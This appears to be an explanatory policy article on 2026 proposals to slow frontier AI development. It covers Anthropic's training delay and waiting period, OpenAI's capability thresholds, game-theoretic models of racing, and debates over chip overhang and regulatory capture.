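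Amodei said that pacing AI development didn't mean stopping training or technical progress, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that this let other people check what the company was doing but didn't slow it down.

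On 30 November he announced measures that would slow it, at least a little. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its ability. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

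Because of the delay, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pre-training and other teams to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research and development continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

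Outsiders can't easily check the delay because they never saw the original schedule. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its IPO filing. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the company very probably did postpone something. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, though it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

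Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period for any newly trained model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research may continue, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety or security work. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

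He also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large increase in capability, with a government agency able to extend the period. The effect would depend on how long each round of improvement already takes. The figures below assume that no work on the successor continues during the wait, so they are the largest slowdowns possible:

| Length of a round with no waiting period | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
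|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.5 times | 1.75 times |
| 30 days | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 7 days | 3 times | 9.6 times | 13.9 times |

A fourteen-day wait would hardly affect a company that replaces its models every four months. It would matter more if AI shortened the rest of each development cycle, so it is better at limiting a future acceleration than at slowing present progress. The wait would also give people some time to study each model before it helped build another. But unless the agency extends it, the wait ends on a fixed date, whether or not people have understood the model.

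Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thought the benefits were large, and believed that people could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The proposal to halt first would reverse that burden of proof by requiring developers to stop until they can show that the next step is safe.

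Amodei's other proposals would give governments more power than the waiting period would. Public agencies or licensed auditors would test frontier models, and the authorities could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Amodei considered two legal ways of controlling the overall pace. One was to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capability. The other, which he preferred, was to forbid models above a certain capability level unless their developers had taken suitable precautions.

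That rule could become a real halt if the agency demanded strong evidence, but it could also become a formality. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk reports, tests and evaluators, but doubts that they would constrain companies, because a company that wanted to get around the rules could do so while following their wording. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic similar to an employee's since mid-October. They can look for violations, but their access doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

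### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore propose limiting how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold, the first of which would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

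OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Developers can calculate a model's perplexity without needing it to cooperate in a test of its skills. But the score depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the essay doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

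OpenAI's thresholds are closer in principle to a halt until friendliness is solved than Anthropic's waiting period is, because waiting alone would not satisfy them. But the thresholds have no numerical limit and no inspector to check compliance, so they would not stop development in practice.

### Calls for stronger action

In late September, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asked for international management of the risks. The Future of Life Institute's policy director responded the same day in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). He welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies couldn't manage the risks alone, but wanted binding oversight. He supported the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had urged countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement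 until researchers had made it safe. Brakel also asked governments to invest in technology for verifying how AI hardware is used, so that the United States and China could reach an agreement later.

Türk's condition is similar to the one in the argument for halting first, though he asked for a limit and not necessarily a complete stop. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, their proposed bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of other advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Both measures differ from a halt until friendliness is solved, because the ban would remain even if researchers solved the problem, and the pause would end once there were rules, even if they hadn't.

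Common Dreams also quotes critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators can't approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later. Official approval could then make continued development look safer than it was.

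The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, opposed even a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. A new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a law in 2027, but Trump could veto it.

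The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't restrict what either may build. The measures and proposals of the past year differ most in what would bring them to an end:

| Measure | What it stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for one part, 28 August for the other |
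| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of the next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Capability research with a new frontier model | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, at every frontier developer | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
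| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | Progress beyond a level of capability | Proof of sufficient safeguards |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Advanced AI development | Comprehensive federal rules |
| MIRI's draft | Large training runs and dangerous research | Development that can proceed without catastrophic risks |

### Conitzer's games

Companies often cite their rivals as the reason they are reluctant to stop. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Conitzer uses game theory to determine when that description is accurate.

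In his model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. If neither starts, both get 0. A player who starts gains 1, but a start by either player causes expected damage *r* to both. (This *r* is unrelated to the returns exponent.) In one version the risks add up, so if both start, each suffers expected damage of 2*r*. In the other, self-improvement is either disastrous whoever starts it or harmless, so a second start adds no risk.

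The table gives one player's result:

| This player | The other player | Risks add up, *r* = 1/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/4 | Risks add up, *r* = 3/2 | Shared risk, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Starts | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Starts | Abstains | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Abstains | Starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *r* = 3/4 and risks that add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other player starts, starting gives −1/2 and abstaining gives −3/4. If the other abstains, starting gives 1/4 and abstaining gives 0. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if both abstained.

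With *r* = 3/2, abstaining is better whatever the other player does. A player who starts gains 1 but loses 1.5, so even a completely selfish company should abstain. More generally, when risks add up, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players benefit if both start, and above 1, neither should start.

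When *r* = 3/2, the shared-risk version has two stable outcomes, one where both players abstain and one where both start. If the other player abstains, abstaining is better, but if the other starts, the danger already exists and starting at least brings the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Both players prefer that neither starts, so each will keep an agreement if it is confident that the other will too.

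The payoffs determine how confident each player must be that the other will abstain. Let *q* be the probability that the other player abstains. A player who starts gets 1 − *r* whatever the other does, and a player who abstains gets −*r* × (1 − *q*) on average. Abstaining is better if *q* is greater than 1/*r*. Each player must therefore be more than two-thirds sure of the other if *r* = 3/2, but only just over 10% sure if *r* = 10.

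More players make this harder. Suppose any one of ten companies could create the danger alone, and each is 95% likely to abstain, independently of the others. Each company then faces only a 63% chance that the other nine all abstain, which is too low when *r* = 3/2.

An agreement to halt needs a penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player would gain by breaking a promise. At *r* = 3/4, a penalty worth more than 1/4 would make abstaining the better choice. In the stag hunt, inspections alone might be enough, because a player who can see that the other has stopped wants to stop too.

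Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between added and shared risks. He compares the shared version to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit small candles safely, but now the shops sell only very large ones. Each might light one because the other will anyway, although both would prefer that neither did. He suggests AI companies may be in a similar position, since everyone is used to everyone else pressing ahead.

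Unlike real governments, the players in his games agree about the size of the risk. If Trump believes that *r* is about 1/4, he faces no dilemma, and neither inspections nor penalties would give him a reason to want a halt. An argument about the first five premises, which concern the size of the danger, might give him one.

### Rivals during a halt

Google's releases have given critics an immediate example of what rivals do while one company slows down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

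The timing doesn't show that Google gained anything from Anthropic's delay. Google must have begun training at least some of these models well before November, and Anthropic released new models of its own in the same month. Any loss to Anthropic is more likely to appear when the delayed model comes out. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, the delay uses up about half its lead.

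The same problem arises between countries. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger and that the United States has other ways to slow China down, so he doesn't see competition as a strong objection to a pause. Chip restrictions make it safer for the United States to pause alone, but they also give China more reason to see any joint agreement as a trick.

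Nora Belrose made a general case against a pause in a 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected a pause that didn't include every important country to move research to places that took less care. She also thought alignment researchers needed to work with advanced models to get useful feedback, and that capability would jump when the pause ended.

Her point about feedback counts most against a long halt, since researchers can still learn a good deal from existing models during a short one. Her point about other countries counts against a partial pause, but much less against an agreement like the one MIRI proposes, which would include China and control the chip supply. Supporters of a halt would still have to explain how to get such an agreement without first settling for something weaker.

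### Hardware and algorithms during a halt

The jump that Belrose feared could be very large. Suppose a halt on large training runs lasts three years, while the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Developers would then have 8 times as many chips and algorithms 27 times as efficient, so the first run after the halt could have about 216 times the effective computing power of the last run before it.

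Companies would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train large models on them. But they would still want chips to run existing models for customers, and could later use them for training. An agreement could limit the total number of chips as well as the size of each training run. The coalition could also let training resume at a limit well below what the hardware allowed and raise it gradually, as Finke envisages. If each step tripled the limit, reaching the 216-fold level would take about five steps.

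Better algorithms would also weaken the limit during the halt. If efficiency tripled every year, the coalition would have to cut the permitted computing power by two-thirds each year to keep capability constant. After five years, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21. A single good chip from 2023 could do that many operations in four months, and nobody could keep track of every such chip.

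These figures are based on the assumption that better algorithms help small runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements had mostly helped large models, so a limit might stay effective considerably longer. Restricting research would also slow improvements in algorithms, since fewer people would be working on them. Researchers could still share methods privately, but most would have lost the salaries and large computers that make the work attractive.

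### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Some opponents think a slowdown would mainly help the companies that ask for it. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that he also asks who would watch the officials with the power to shut a company down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic as early as 2025 of using fear to obtain favourable regulation.

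The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with this reading of Anthropic's motives. According to UA.News, he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the AI debate is public, and the public largely distrusts the industry. Amodei's rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company that used existing models could ignore most of them.

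A full halt on large training runs would affect the leading AI companies most directly, because only they can afford such runs. But it would also protect them from competition, since the company with the best model on the day of the halt could go on selling it and no newcomer could train a better one. Governments could reduce that advantage by requiring the company to license its model to competitors, but this would spread access to the most capable system available.

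Anthropic's record in Washington is a reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law research group, said that the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. One of Anthropic's lobbyists later promised to revise the draft. Bullock agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks people should judge the company by its actions. He wants someone to write the strong federal bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.
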